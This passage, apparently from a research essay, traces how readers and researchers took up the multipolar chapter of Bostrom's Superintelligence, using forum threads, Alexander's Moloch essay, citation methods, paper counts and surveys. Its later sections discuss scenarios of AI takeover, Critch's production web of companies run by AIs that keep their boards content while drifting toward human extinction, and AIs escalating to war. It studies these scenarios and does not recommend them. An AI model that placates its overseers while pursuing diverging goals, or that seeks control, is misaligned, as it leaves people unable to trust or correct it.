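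In week 19, on the return of a singleton, Grace questioned Bostrom's appeal to the long trend toward larger political units. She wrote that countries have grown, but individuals may be making more of their own decisions than ever, so the trend doesn't obviously lead to one ruler of everything. Much of the discussion that week was about whether copies of one person would cooperate. One member planned that if he learned he was a copy, he would sign a contract to forfeit his life savings if he acted selfishly toward the others. Another expected to go on cooperating well with copies but to become gradually less altruistic toward them, because the giver of a favor remembers the sacrifice and not the benefit.

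Around seven of that week's 35 comments debated whether a programmer could make a machine truly care about people. That question belongs to the control chapters and has nothing to do with many AIs. Moving those comments to the other side of the comparison lowers the ratio from 1.14 to about 1.05.

### Meditations on Moloch

The most influential response to the multipolar chapter came before the reading group started. In July 2014, while still reading *Superintelligence*, Scott Alexander wrote *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) about a passage on page 173 that "jumped out" at him. The passage describes a future in which billions or trillions of roughly human-sized agents compete until perhaps nobody conscious is left. Alexander immediately connected it with Hanson's ems. He thought he might review the whole book later.

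Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a very long essay, appeared seventeen days later. Its title refers to a god to whom people sacrificed children, and Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. He used it for any competition that makes everyone worse off although nobody wants it to, and called these situations "multipolar traps".

In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone installs one, every farm earns $700. But a farmer who then disconnects his filter earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Whatever the rest do, each farmer earns $299 more without a filter, so they drift back toward zero even though they can all see the better arrangement, because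 none of them can achieve it alone.

In the general version, people compete for something, such as profit or military strength, and get a chance to sacrifice some other value for a competitive edge. Those who take it prosper, and the rest have to copy them or disappear. In the end everyone is about where they started relative to one another, but the value is gone. Alexander imagined a crowded island where rats that stop making art to spend more time looking for food slowly replace those that don't.

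He then asked why the world isn't already much worse, and gave four reasons. People sometimes have more resources than they need. Exploitation has physical limits, because a starved worker gets little done. Firms and politicians have to please customers, employees and voters to win. And people can coordinate through governments, custom and friendship.

Alexander argued that AI technology could remove all four, and here he relied on *Superintelligence*. In Bostrom's account, digital minds can multiply fast enough to use up the surplus, and they escape physical limits such as the nine months of a human pregnancy. Once machines do every job better and more cheaply than people, a firm no longer has to please human workers, or human customers who have no income. Coordination also fails if some of the parties are far more powerful than everyone else combined. In a passage Alexander quoted from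 Bostrom, consciousness is the last thing to disappear.

Scott Alexander borrowed two ideas from Robin Hanson. One was that the present is a "dream time", a rare period of plenty in which people can afford art and philosophy, and the other was ems, or emulated people. Alexander described two ways history might end badly. In "Eliezer Yudkowsky's nightmare" a superintelligence pursues some arbitrary goal, and in "Robin Hanson's nightmare" ems copy and edit themselves in endless competition. Alexander thought Hanson was wrong not to call the second outcome a nightmare.

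Except in its solution, the essay gives the world of many AIs as much attention as the world of one, and arguably more, because most of its length is about competition.

Alexander concluded that a community couldn't protect what it values by walling itself off from competition. It would eventually face foreign armies, companies or technology, and would have to compete or spend more and more on keeping them out. He thought the "only way" to save human values is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe" who looks after them. In his reading, the "whole point" of *Superintelligence* is that this is possible. A fast takeoff could give one AI a decisive strategic advantage, and if that AI shares human values, it can end the competition for good. If several rivals were likely to reach superintelligence at about the same time, he wrote, we would be "super-doomed".

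A fast takeoff is therefore the hopeful part of Alexander's story, though it frightens most readers of Bostrom. In his 2016 Slate Star Codex follow-up on the ascended economy, he said he wasn't very worried about automated companies because he expected a fast takeoff.

### Readers and critics

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people read *Meditations on Moloch*, but there are good signs that it was widely read. In his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith calls it an "influential piece of rationalist canon", meaning the writings that people around LessWrong expect one another to know. Someone who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members look for the most effective ways of doing good, called it Alexander's "master work". One person there wrote that it had changed how they saw the world "at a pretty fundamental level", and another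 was confused by it and asked for guidance. LessWrong has a topic page for Moloch, and Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, on why institutions fail, has a chapter called "Moloch's Toolbox".

Much of the criticism was about whether the traps are as common as Alexander suggested. One blogger went through the examples in order and argued that Alexander had assumed purely selfish people who deal with each other only once. Real people have families and friends, and they usually meet again, which gives them a reason to cooperate. They can also foresee trouble, unlike rats or genes. Rival companies sometimes merge instead of competing until one fails, as PayPal and X.com did in 2000. And humanity escaped the Malthusian trap, at least for now, because innovation outpaced population growth and then birth rates fell.

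These objections are strong against the essay as an account of today's world but weaker against its account of the future, because Bostrom's main point in the chapter is that copying minds could bring back the conditions humanity escaped. A falling birth rate would not stop a program that doubles every hour. The objection about repeated dealings holds up better, since copies of one person might trust each other more than strangers do, as some in the reading group expected, and nobody knows how well advanced AIs would negotiate.

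Several LessWrong readers objected to Alexander's claim that a monarch is the one ruler who has won every competition and so is free of the incentives that trap everyone else. They replied that kings and dictators depend on generals and officials, and have to keep competing with rivals for their support. This is right about human rulers, but a superintelligence might need no supporters. It would then be closer than any human monarch to what Alexander wanted, and also harder to remove.

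In the week 18 thread of the reading group, someone answered one of Grace's questions about evolution with a link to the essay. Another member objected that Alexander had overlooked ethics, arguing that rules about fairness and justice push people to coordinate even when no ruler forces them to, so ethics works as a "distributed Gardener". The two then argued over how fragile human values are, and neither returned to Bostrom's chapter.

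Carlsmith's response, written years later, is the most thorough. He restates Alexander's argument in three steps: the most powerful competitor wins, power has no necessary connection with goodness, and so trading goodness for power always improves the odds of winning. He thinks that how far this holds depends on questions Alexander left open, such as how uncompetitive goodness really is and how much more a superintelligence would coordinate than humans do. Alexander had admitted that central control risks producing a Stalin, and had called the choice between control and freedom a hard tradeoff. But Carlsmith observes that by the end Alexander "seems to have picked sides", in favor of what Bostrom calls a singleton.

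### A case that fits more than one explanation

*Meditations on Moloch* clearly engages with the multipolar chapter. Alexander named Bostrom and Hanson, quoted the book several times, and extended the argument well beyond what either had written. He also used that argument against a later part of *Superintelligence*. In chapter 13, Bostrom had suggested that people who would welcome machines as a higher form of life could still leave humanity a tiny share of the universe. Alexander replied that an AI with a goal might agree to this, but that under competition nobody is in charge who could set that share aside.

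It is harder to say whether Alexander returned to the lone-AI picture. His conclusion did, and a reader who accepted it would have had good reason to work on the subjects of the control chapters. He argued at length that a singleton is necessary, rather than assuming it, but he spent only a few sentences on whether one is likely, and those mostly repeated Bostrom. The essay offers no plan for a slow takeoff, only the prediction that we are doomed. Alexander did not ask what might make a world of many AIs somewhat less bad, and a reader who found him convincing would probably have thought the question pointless.

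This could explain why the multipolar chapter drew lively discussion but few proposals. Readers could find competition among AIs frightening and important, and still think that the way to deal with it was to get a single AI right. The reading group's exchange about citizen units followed the same reasoning on a smaller scale. Neither case shows how common this reasoning was among people who chose research topics.

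The essay also helped separate the ideas from the book. Alexander gave credit, but his name for the problem, "Moloch", was much catchier, and people who use it don't need to mention chapter 11. Beren Millidge's keynote at a December 2025 workshop, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), is a small example. In discussing worlds with many AIs, he credited Hanson with *The Age of Em* and Alexander with "various things", and called the subject "still fairly underexplored". He left out the multipolar chapter, although he used Bostrom's term "singleton" in the same passage. One speaker's list proves little about the field, but it is consistent with people taking up the chapter's ideas and crediting a popularizer instead of Bostrom.

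The chapter's best-known image is of a technologically advanced society with nobody conscious in it, which Bostrom called "a Disneyland with no children". *Takeoff & Takeover* (Raemon, 2022), a collection of LessWrong posts, uses the passage as an epigraph, credited to Bostrom. The posts that follow include a report on when transformative AI will arrive, two on how an AI or its owners might seize control, and an overview of proposals for building safe AI.

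## What do citation and publication counts show?

Reviews and forum threads show how a few hundred people at most responded to the two books, mostly within two years of publication. Citations come from many more readers over a longer period, but a citation index can't show whether researchers neglected the multipolar chapter, because it counts citations of the whole book. Counts of research papers by subject are more useful because they measure how little people wrote about many competing AIs, though not how readers received that work.

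### Three totals for one book

Hanson's online CV, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists 151 citations for *The Age of Em* as of April 11, 2022, but doesn't name the index he used. CitEc, an index of economics research, lists one citation for the book in its profile *Robin Hanson* as of April 11, 2026. Rankless, whose profile *Robin Hanson* is built on the open database OpenAlex, also lists one.

Most of the difference presumably comes from what each index covers and how well it handles books. CitEc found only one work that cites Hanson's book, a 2024 article by Ryan Murphy on prediction markets and economic growth. Both profiles also seem to mix up people with similar names. CitEc credits Hanson, an economist, with a paper on quantum computing hardware, and Rankless credits him with several in the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*. Taking Hanson's total from one index and Bostrom's from another could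 change the ratio between the books by a factor of 150.

Even an accurate citation count for *The Age of Em* would understate interest in its subject, because Hanson had been writing about emulations since 1994. His CV lists 163 citations for four other works on emulations or on economic growth with machine intelligence, slightly more than the book has.

Scholars seem to have used *The Age of Em*. By the CV's figures, it had sold over 11,000 copies and had about 14 citations per thousand copies sold. *The Elephant in the Brain*, Hanson's 2018 book with Kevin Simler on hidden motives, had sold over 21,000 copies and had 113 citations, or about five per thousand. *The Age of Em* had been out 19 months longer, which probably explains only part of the gap.

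*Superintelligence* is cited far more widely than *The Age of Em*, but its citation total doesn't measure how much the multipolar chapter was used. The total would be the same whether every citing work used that chapter or none did.

### What citing authors take from a book

Citation-context analysis, which means reading the sentences around each citation, could fill this gap. *How Influential is Brooks' Law?* (McCain and Salvucci, 2005) applied it to *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks's 1975 book of essays on managing large software projects. Brooks's Law is the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. McCain and Salvucci copied out 574 passages citing the book from 497 journal articles published up to May 1999, then sorted the passages by the idea each one used. Two pairs of coders tested the scheme independently and agreed about 90 percent of the time.

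McCain and Salvucci expected Brooks's Law to be the main idea people cited from *The Mythical Man-Month*. It accounted for 120 of the 513 passages they could classify, or 23 percent. Another 15 percent cited the book only in general terms, often as a classic. The rest covered project planning, software documentation, the value of prototypes and several other subjects. In the 2006 journal version of the study, they put the share for Brooks's Law below 30 percent and found that different fields concentrated on different ideas.

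In a 1978 study of chemistry, Henry Small found 68 percent agreement on the main idea of highly cited books, about three times the figure for Brooks's Law. Some famous books evidently remain a source of many ideas. If people cite *Superintelligence* for a wide range of ideas, as they do Brooks's book, the absence of one long chapter from those citations would be harder to explain than if they cite it only for the danger of a machine that escapes control.

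Even so, some of Brooks's ideas received little attention. Only six passages mentioned the "second system effect", his warning that designers tend to overload the second system they build. This low count can be explained without reference to framing.

McCain and Salvucci also describe an earlier study by Mizruchi and Fein of how researchers used a classic paper in organizational theory. The paper's model had three components. Researchers who cited it tended to focus on one or another of them, and sometimes misrepresented it. A study of citations to *Superintelligence* should look for the same selective focus and misrepresentation.

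### How to do this for Superintelligence

Nobody appears to have published such a study of *Superintelligence*. One would start with a random sample of works that cite the book, drawn from an index that includes conference papers, books and preprints. McCain and Salvucci's source contained almost only journal articles, which would be a serious limitation for AI research. Coders would then give each citing passage one of these codes.

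| Code | Idea used in the citing passage | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| General | The book as a whole, or danger from AI in general | Neither |
| Takeoff | Speed of takeoff, or whether one project will win | Neither |
| Motives | What an AI would want, and how that could end in disaster | Neither |
| Control, with one code per chapter | Containing an AI, types of AI, giving it values, choosing the values | Control |
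| Multipolar life | Wages, capital, population, copied workers, loss of consciousness | Multipolar |
| Return of a singleton | A second transition, or union by treaty | Multipolar, also reported separately |
| Borderline | Institution design, races between projects | Reported separately |
| Unclear | No identifiable idea | Left out |

The control chapters have separate codes, which make it possible to check whether chapter 10 did as badly among researchers as among reviewers. The return of a singleton also has its own code, so that papers citing the multipolar chapter for its ending are not counted as showing interest in life with many AIs.

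Coders should also record page numbers and the edition, since the hardcover and paperback have different page numbers. If the reference list doesn't give the edition, or the page doesn't match the idea being cited, it is safer to go by the idea.

The multipolar chapter has 32 of the 125 pages in the five chapters, so if chapters were cited in proportion to their length, it would get about 26 of every 100 citations that use any of them. It would get about 15 with an R of 0.5, and about four with the reviewers' R of 0.13. Telling 26 percent from 15 percent with reasonable confidence takes about 110 such citations. If one citation in five uses these chapters, which is only a guess, coders would have to read about 550 passages, close to the number McCain and Salvucci read. That would take two people a few weeks.

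Coding errors could badly distort the result because one group is so much smaller than the other. Suppose 4 citations are multipolar and 96 are on control, and coders put one in ten of each kind in the wrong group. They would record about 13 multipolar citations and 87 on control, which would raise R from 0.12 to 0.44 and make strong neglect look like a borderline case. McCain and Salvucci's coders negotiated their disagreements, and here a second coder should also recheck every passage in the multipolar group.

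### How few papers were about many AIs?

The number of papers on a subject is easier to measure because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets Bostrom, but deciding which papers count as AI safety is hard.

For *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel collected research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society fundamentally. They aimed for nearly complete coverage of formal publications by safety organizations from 2016 to 2020, about 360 items, and added some 570 others. They sorted everything into either "technical safety", which covers the design and understanding of AI systems, or "meta safety", which covers subjects such as forecasting and governance. A paper on competing AIs could go in either group, so the database doesn't show what share of the research was on that subject. Their examples of technical safety include alignment,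 robustness and decision theory, but nothing specifically about how AIs interact, which is a small hint of how people divided up the field around 2020.

More importantly, Riedel and Deibel left out any work that its authors would probably have written even without a concern for transformative AI. This is sensible in a guide to the safety field, but it excludes most of what computer scientists have written about interacting programs. Riedel and Deibel also warned that the drawbacks of measuring research by counting papers or citations are "massive".

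In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) treated multi-agent safety as a separate category, which they defined as understanding and reducing risks from interactions between AI systems. They found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published from January 2022 to July 2024, and put each in the category that fit it best. None was mainly about multi-agent safety.

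Three major machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. A language model read every title and abstract and classed 2,328 of the papers as AI safety, and 45 of those as multi-agent safety. Three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, so the safety counts mostly describe recent research.

| Subject | Company papers, 2022–2024 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
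|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, or how models work inside | 19 (24%) | 657 (28%) |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 (13%) | 298 (13%) |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 (11%) | 55 (2.4%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 45 (1.9%) |
| Limiting the harm an untrusted AI can do | 0 | 9 (0.4%) |
| Deliberately building misaligned models to study | 1 (1%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| All safety papers | 80 | 2,328 |

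Papers on the subject were heavily outnumbered in both collections. Five conference categories are closest to the control chapters of *Superintelligence*: training models to behave well, supervising AIs that are hard for people to judge, safeguards, monitoring, and limiting untrusted AIs. Together they have 882 papers, almost 20 for every paper on multi-agent safety. Bostrom wrote 2.9 pages on control for every page of the multipolar chapter, so by this rough comparison the imbalance was about seven times as large at the conferences as in the book.

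The comparison is loose, because a paper on wages in an economy of AIs would probably appear in an economics journal. Some work on many AIs may also be in the policy and strategy categories, which have 34 papers in total. Counting all 34 as multipolar would still leave a ratio of 11 to one.

### Reasons to doubt the zero

Finding no papers about many AIs among 80 company safety papers is only weak evidence that the topic was rarer at companies than at the conferences. If 1.9 percent of company safety papers were about many AIs, as at the conferences, there would still be about a 21 percent chance of finding none among 80.

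Delaney and colleagues may also have missed some papers. Their search of preprints required a safety-related term in the title, and a coding error had excluded relevant papers from an earlier version of their study. In a comment on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a LessWrong post about the report, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy said the data left out about half of Google DeepMind's work in that field for the same period. It is unknown whether the study missed as much of the work on many AIs.

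Delaney and colleagues' multi-agent count also leaves out some research that involves several AIs. In "debate", two AIs criticize each other's arguments while a human judges. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person works with many copies of a trusted AI, and developers train a stronger AI to imitate the team. Delaney and colleagues reasonably put both under human feedback, because their purpose is to help people supervise a powerful system. They also note that they left out DeepMind's papers on interactions between agents in general, because these were not specifically about safety.

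The table gives more direct evidence against the idea that the lone-AI picture kept the number of multi-agent safety papers down. Like multi-agent safety, research on limiting an untrusted AI had no company papers, and it had only a fifth as many conference papers. This work fits the picture of one dangerous machine very well and is close to what Bostrom discusses in chapter 9. Research on deliberately misaligned models also fits that picture and was just as scarce. If the lone-AI picture had determined what the field worked on, there should have been more of both.

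Commercial incentives may partly explain the shortage. Delaney and colleagues considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They did not expect these incentives to grow much in three areas with few or no papers, including multi-agent safety, and thought progress there might be slow without outside funding. Google DeepMind nevertheless published the paper by Tomašev and colleagues the following year.

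Of the 954 conference safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had an identifiable link to a safety organization or funder. This count is a lower bound, but it suggests that most of the authors came from outside the community that read *Superintelligence* together on LessWrong. The low share of multi-agent papers is therefore mainly evidence about machine-learning researchers in general, who may have picked up the habit of studying one model at a time from their own field.

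Much of the community's writing never becomes a conference paper. Riedel and Deibel counted 92 formal papers on technical safety in 2019 and 82 in 2020. When they included blog posts and other web pages, the total rose from 125 to 161. They called their coverage of such posts haphazard, so even the direction of the trend is uncertain. One could also compare the number of forum posts tagged "multipolar scenarios" with the number tagged for control topics. But people apply tags by hand, and an essay on competition between AIs may be tagged "Moloch" instead.

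All of these counts measure supply. To find R for the field, someone would have to compare the citation counts of the 45 multi-agent papers with those of control papers of the same age from the same conferences. The ages must match because recent papers have had little time to be cited.

### What researchers believed, and what they worked on

Papers on worlds with many AIs might be a small share of the total because researchers think such worlds are unlikely or harmless. Surveys could test this, but the best-known ones asked how likely a catastrophe is, not how it would happen. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran between 2012 and 2014. People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 percent, and technical researchers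 put it at around 7 percent. Neither figure shows how many AIs the respondents had in mind.

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) asked the more useful question of which scenarios researchers considered most likely. In August 2020 they sent the survey to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The recipients included people at MIRI, at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and at AI Impacts, the project Katja Grace helped found. The lone-AI picture should have been at least as dominant among them as anywhere else.

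Clarke and colleagues traced the original scenarios to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They concluded that researchers should examine the likelihood of different scenarios in more detail, partly because most had received limited scrutiny. Their poll is some evidence against a settled consensus, since there is little reason to poll a field about its scenarios if everyone agrees on one. The limited scrutiny also suggests that multipolar scenarios were not the only ones neglected.

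The survey is less useful for estimating how many people expected a world of many AIs. The scenarios in discussions of AI risk are hard to sort by how many AIs they involve. A war between AI-equipped states is multipolar, for example, but people could misuse one AI or many. Clarke and colleagues also published only a shortened version of their results, and 60 of the 135 people they asked did not reply. If 25 of the 75 respondents had thought a multipolar disaster most likely, the share of all 135 who thought so could have been anywhere from 19 to 63 percent. McLean's interviews from 2024 are more recent, but 17 people are too few to estimate a percentage from.

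If a better survey found, though, that researchers assign 30 percent of the danger to worlds with many AIs, while 2 percent of their papers are about such worlds, that would be strong evidence that disbelief did not cause the shortage of papers. It would not show that the researchers had chosen badly. Effort should depend on both how likely the danger is and how much good another paper would do, and a researcher may take a danger seriously without having any idea how to reduce it. The readers who discussed citizen units on LessWrong were in roughly this position.

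Research on a single AI can also help in a world with many AIs. An AI that deceives its owner is dangerous whether or not it has competitors, so a paper on detecting deception is relevant to both cases. But research on obedience would not stop wages from falling or populations of copied minds from growing.

A gap between researchers' papers and their beliefs is hard to interpret, and so is a match. Suppose researchers assigned 2 percent of the danger to worlds with many AIs, and 2 percent of their papers were about such worlds. The picture of a lone AI might still have shaped both the beliefs and the papers. To find out, a survey would have to ask researchers how they arrived at their estimates.

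The most useful comparison would come from a survey of what each researcher works on and what they expect to happen. If those who expected many AIs mostly studied them, the low share of papers would be due to the small number of such researchers. If they mostly worked on controlling a single AI anyway, the next step would be to ask them why.

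## What reasons were given for setting the multipolar material aside?

Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers about why they worked on a single AI instead of many, but some of them gave their reasons in reviews, essays and comment threads between 2014 and 2021. The four main ones were that one project will probably win, that a world of many AIs would soon give way to something else, that research on control helps either way, and that there is little anyone can do about a multipolar outcome. Some of the people who gave these reasons did not themselves expect a single-AI outcome.

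### One project will probably win

Bostrom's case for a single winner takes up two chapters of *Superintelligence*. Chapter 4 is about speed, and its main formula is:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to increase once an AI reached roughly human level, first because the AI would attract money and talent, and later because it would do much of the work itself. "Crossover" is his term for the point where most further improvement comes from the AI's own work.

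After the crossover, effort depends on how intelligent the system already is. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low, because one missing insight could complete a system whose other parts were ready, a project could buy more hardware, and an AI could read the whole internet. He concluded that the takeoff would probably last years at most, though he didn't rule out decades.

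In Chapter 5, Bostrom argued that a fast takeoff could give the leading project decisive power. Grace (2014) summarized his reasoning in *Superintelligence 7*. The leader in past technology races was typically a few months to a few years ahead, so a takeoff lasting days would end before the nearest rival's began. Bostrom added that the leader might win even if a rival's takeoff had begun, because growth would be accelerating. He thought a project with a decisive strategic advantage was more likely to form a singleton if a superintelligence made the decision than if people did.

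Peter McCluskey, the investor who later reviewed *The Age of Em*, reviewed *Superintelligence* in July 2014. He wrote that takeoff speed was "pretty much the only cause" of his disagreement with Bostrom about whether a single winner would emerge. He thought Bostrom gave an implausibly high probability to a takeoff lasting days, and had hardly checked that estimate against what people know about how intelligence evolved and how software improves.

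In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace reconstructed the argument of chapter 4 in ten steps and said she didn't think it held. The step she found most controversial was that fast progress before the crossover would either become explosive or mean that the crossover was near. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. If its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. A company can therefore use its own products every day and still be very far from the crossover.

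A participant in that week's discussion also doubted that the easy gains would still be available, because a machine that could read extremely fast would probably have read most of the internet before it reached human level. This is roughly what happened with language models. Developers trained them on much of the internet's text while the models were still far below human ability at most work.

In the July 2014 post where he also counted other people's reviews, Hanson doubted that one project could get far ahead of the rest. He saw intelligence as a large collection of tools, each suited to certain tasks. A system that is much better at everything needs better versions of thousands of these tools, and he didn't believe that a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce so many improvements alone. He argued that better software helps people write better software,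 but that it helps the project's competitors too. If the project kept its discoveries secret, it would lose the sales that could pay for its growth. Hanson compared Bostrom's scenario to what a person in the year 1000 might picture on hearing that "industry" was coming, which was a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

That November, Hanson added that Bostrom analyzed the consequences of such an explosion well but gave no argument for expecting one. This is a little unfair, because chapter 4 does contain an argument, but Grace's reconstruction of it has a gap almost exactly where Hanson objected. Bostrom gives reasons to expect more effort and perhaps lower recalcitrance, but much less reason to expect one project to contribute more to its own progress than the rest of the world does.

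In a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Even then its output would be only $10 trillion, compared with roughly $80 trillion a year for the world economy. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. Another participant replied that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could steal from it or control its armies. Christiano answered that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to lose their own to it. He did agree with Bostrom that a very fast and unexpected jump in ability would give one project a decisive advantage.

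McCluskey had predicted that people who expected a single winner even after a slow takeoff would wish Bostrom had analyzed that case in more detail. Five years later, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to supply that analysis from historical examples in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He was responding to people who had told him Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's picture of one AI built by one project was very unrealistic. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that within a few months he had realized one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed", and he offered an improved version.

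People argued for a single winner, attacked that argument, and sometimes changed their own arguments. A reader who followed the debate, sided with Bostrom and spent little time on the multipolar chapter was judging the evidence. But that reader might have chosen the same research topic as someone who knew only his conclusion and could easily have taken it for granted.

The expectation of a single winner also no longer depends entirely on takeoff speed. According to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a more recent post in favor of decentralized futures, most plausible scenarios in which AGI arrives within a few years lean toward one center of power. In some, an AI escapes control, but in others a government nationalizes the leading companies or they work closely together. Hanson's objection doesn't apply to nationalization, because a government can take over other people's innovations without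 outpacing them.

### A world of many AIs would be brief

Even someone who doubts that the first project will win may think the period of competition would be too short to matter much. Bostrom ended the multipolar chapter with the possibility of a second transition, from emulations to a stronger kind of AI. McCluskey treated this as likely. He described the chapter as being about worlds dominated by emulations, and expected AIs with cleaner designs to replace the emulations eventually because such AIs could improve themselves faster. In his view, the em world therefore "isn't really an alternative" to the scenarios in the rest of the book.

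He applied this to two of the dangers. One was that competition would drive out human traits, which he said Slate Star Codex had discussed more fully. He thought that if emulations and other AIs arrived close enough together for people to influence which came first, the interval would be too short for competition to have large effects. The other danger was that many humans might lack the resources to survive. He called this scary but less bad than extinction, which would also prevent later generations from existing. A reader can accept that judgment about what matters most whether they expect one AI or many.

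McCluskey set aside emulations more than competition among AIs. He wrote that "AGI(s)" would replace the ems, so the successor could be several AIs. He also disputed Bostrom's claim that developing other AI first would eliminate the risks of emulation. He thought it more likely than Bostrom did that several independently designed AIs would form what he called a weakly coordinated singleton, which could leave both dangers unresolved. He is therefore a poor example of someone who dismissed multipolar futures because he pictured one machine.

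A period that is short in calendar time could also be long for ems, which would run much faster than people, and early conditions may have lasting effects. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* includes the question of how much values held near the start would influence a competitive world in the long run, and a similar question about institutions, technical standards and the locations of cities. If the influence is large, a brief multipolar period could determine what later AIs are like.

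A participant in the reading group's week 7 discussion made a more general version of the argument. He thought a single AI would almost certainly take control eventually, because that arrangement is stable and could arise long after the first AIs. This follows if a single AI can take control at any time and never loses it. But the case for ignoring the multipolar period depends on this happening soon. If the chance is 1 percent each year, for example, there is a 63 percent chance that it will have happened within a century. The average wait is also a century, which is plenty of time for wages to collapse and for copied minds to multiply.

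### Control research helps in either case

McCluskey thought it unclear how much of Bostrom's material on control depended on a single winner. He thought giving an AI good values was almost as desirable in a world with several AIs as in a world with one. A reader he addressed as Paul, possibly Christiano, replied that he saw most of the problems as relevant to a world of many AIs, and that Bostrom probably did too. Paul thought a singleton was not very likely, but had "little trouble finding common ground" with Bostrom.

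Paul and McCluskey also disagreed about how human-like emulations would remain. Paul thought that many small modifications could produce minds very different from ours, perhaps just by trying changes and keeping those that worked. McCluskey answered that the few drugs known to improve productivity, such as caffeine, hardly change a person's humanity, so he expected most improvements to emulations to be things like greater speed. If Paul was right, the problem of giving machines good values would arise even in an economy of emulations. Paul guessed that preventing this drift away from human minds would take some work but not be very hard.

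In 2017 the same reason came up in comments on *Utopia in the Fog*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that called for more research on futures with many powerful agents. One commenter expected "a world full of many superintelligent systems" by default, but said this made little difference to how much alignment, the work of getting AIs to do what people want, mattered. He thought it mainly raised the standard, because a safe AI would have to compete with unsafe ones. The essayist replied that if no AI was about to take over, people could build many prototypes and discard the bad ones, so some research on getting a design right the first time would be less urgent. He added that groups of well-meaning agents can fight because they distrust one another, and he doubted that building one good agent and copying it would be enough to make a large system of agents work well.

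The most detailed challenge to this reason came from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he described how humanity might die out without any one AI or person causing it. Companies adopt software that can do managers' jobs, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction and utilities, until together they can operate without anyone else. They sell people very cheap goods, so nobody can show in court that they do harm. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone realizes the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they are too well defended for anyone to stop them, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water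 and oxygen.

Critch called this network of companies a "production web" and retold the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, whereas in the original version the companies bypassed them. The ending is the same each time, because competition rewards whoever takes the next step. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. He therefore thought that aligning or shutting down a particular AI would not be enough without also reducing the competitive pressure.

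The forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* page lists 65 comments on the post, more than any of the three reading-group posts on Bostrom's chapter received. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the AIs in the stories were simply failing their own users, which is the ordinary control problem. Christiano agreed. He couldn't see why shareholders would stop receiving anything if each company's AI really served them, or why an honest AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

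Critch replied that the board might have told its AI not to. Regular meetings slow a company down, so a board under pressure would ask its AI to check in less often, even after the AI warned that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but none could arrange it. He also said that alignment comes in degrees and that tiny failures add up. If an AI has a 99.99 percent chance of getting each decision right, its chance of getting a million independent decisions all right is practically zero. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its owners happy for the moment while drifting from what they want is a standard example of misalignment.

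This disagreement is partly about the word "aligned" and partly about how much a company or country gains by neglecting human needs. Christiano thought the gain was tiny. He imagined an economy that saves 99 percent of its income and a group that saves only 95 percent, and estimated that the group's share of the world would halve while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the share would fall by only a little under a third, which strengthens his point. A group could spend five times as much of its income on people as its rivals do and still keep most of its share for a very long time. Critch accepted that supporting humans would cost little in the long run. He worried about the early period, when companies that pursue only growth might get ahead before anyone agrees on rules.

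Carl Shulman thought such an agreement would be feasible. He argued that a few leading powers could force a slowdown, and that leaders whose AI advisors honestly warned them of extinction would have strong reasons to cooperate, as they have had with nuclear weapons. Critch still put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom between cultures at 10 percent or more this century, and the chance of a takeover by one AI at about 3 percent at most. Another commenter described how war could start even if each country's military AI pursued its leaders' goals, because the AIs were bad at bargaining and committed themselves to automatic retaliation. Someone replied that leaders were unlikely to hand such decisions irreversibly to AIs that couldn't foresee the result.

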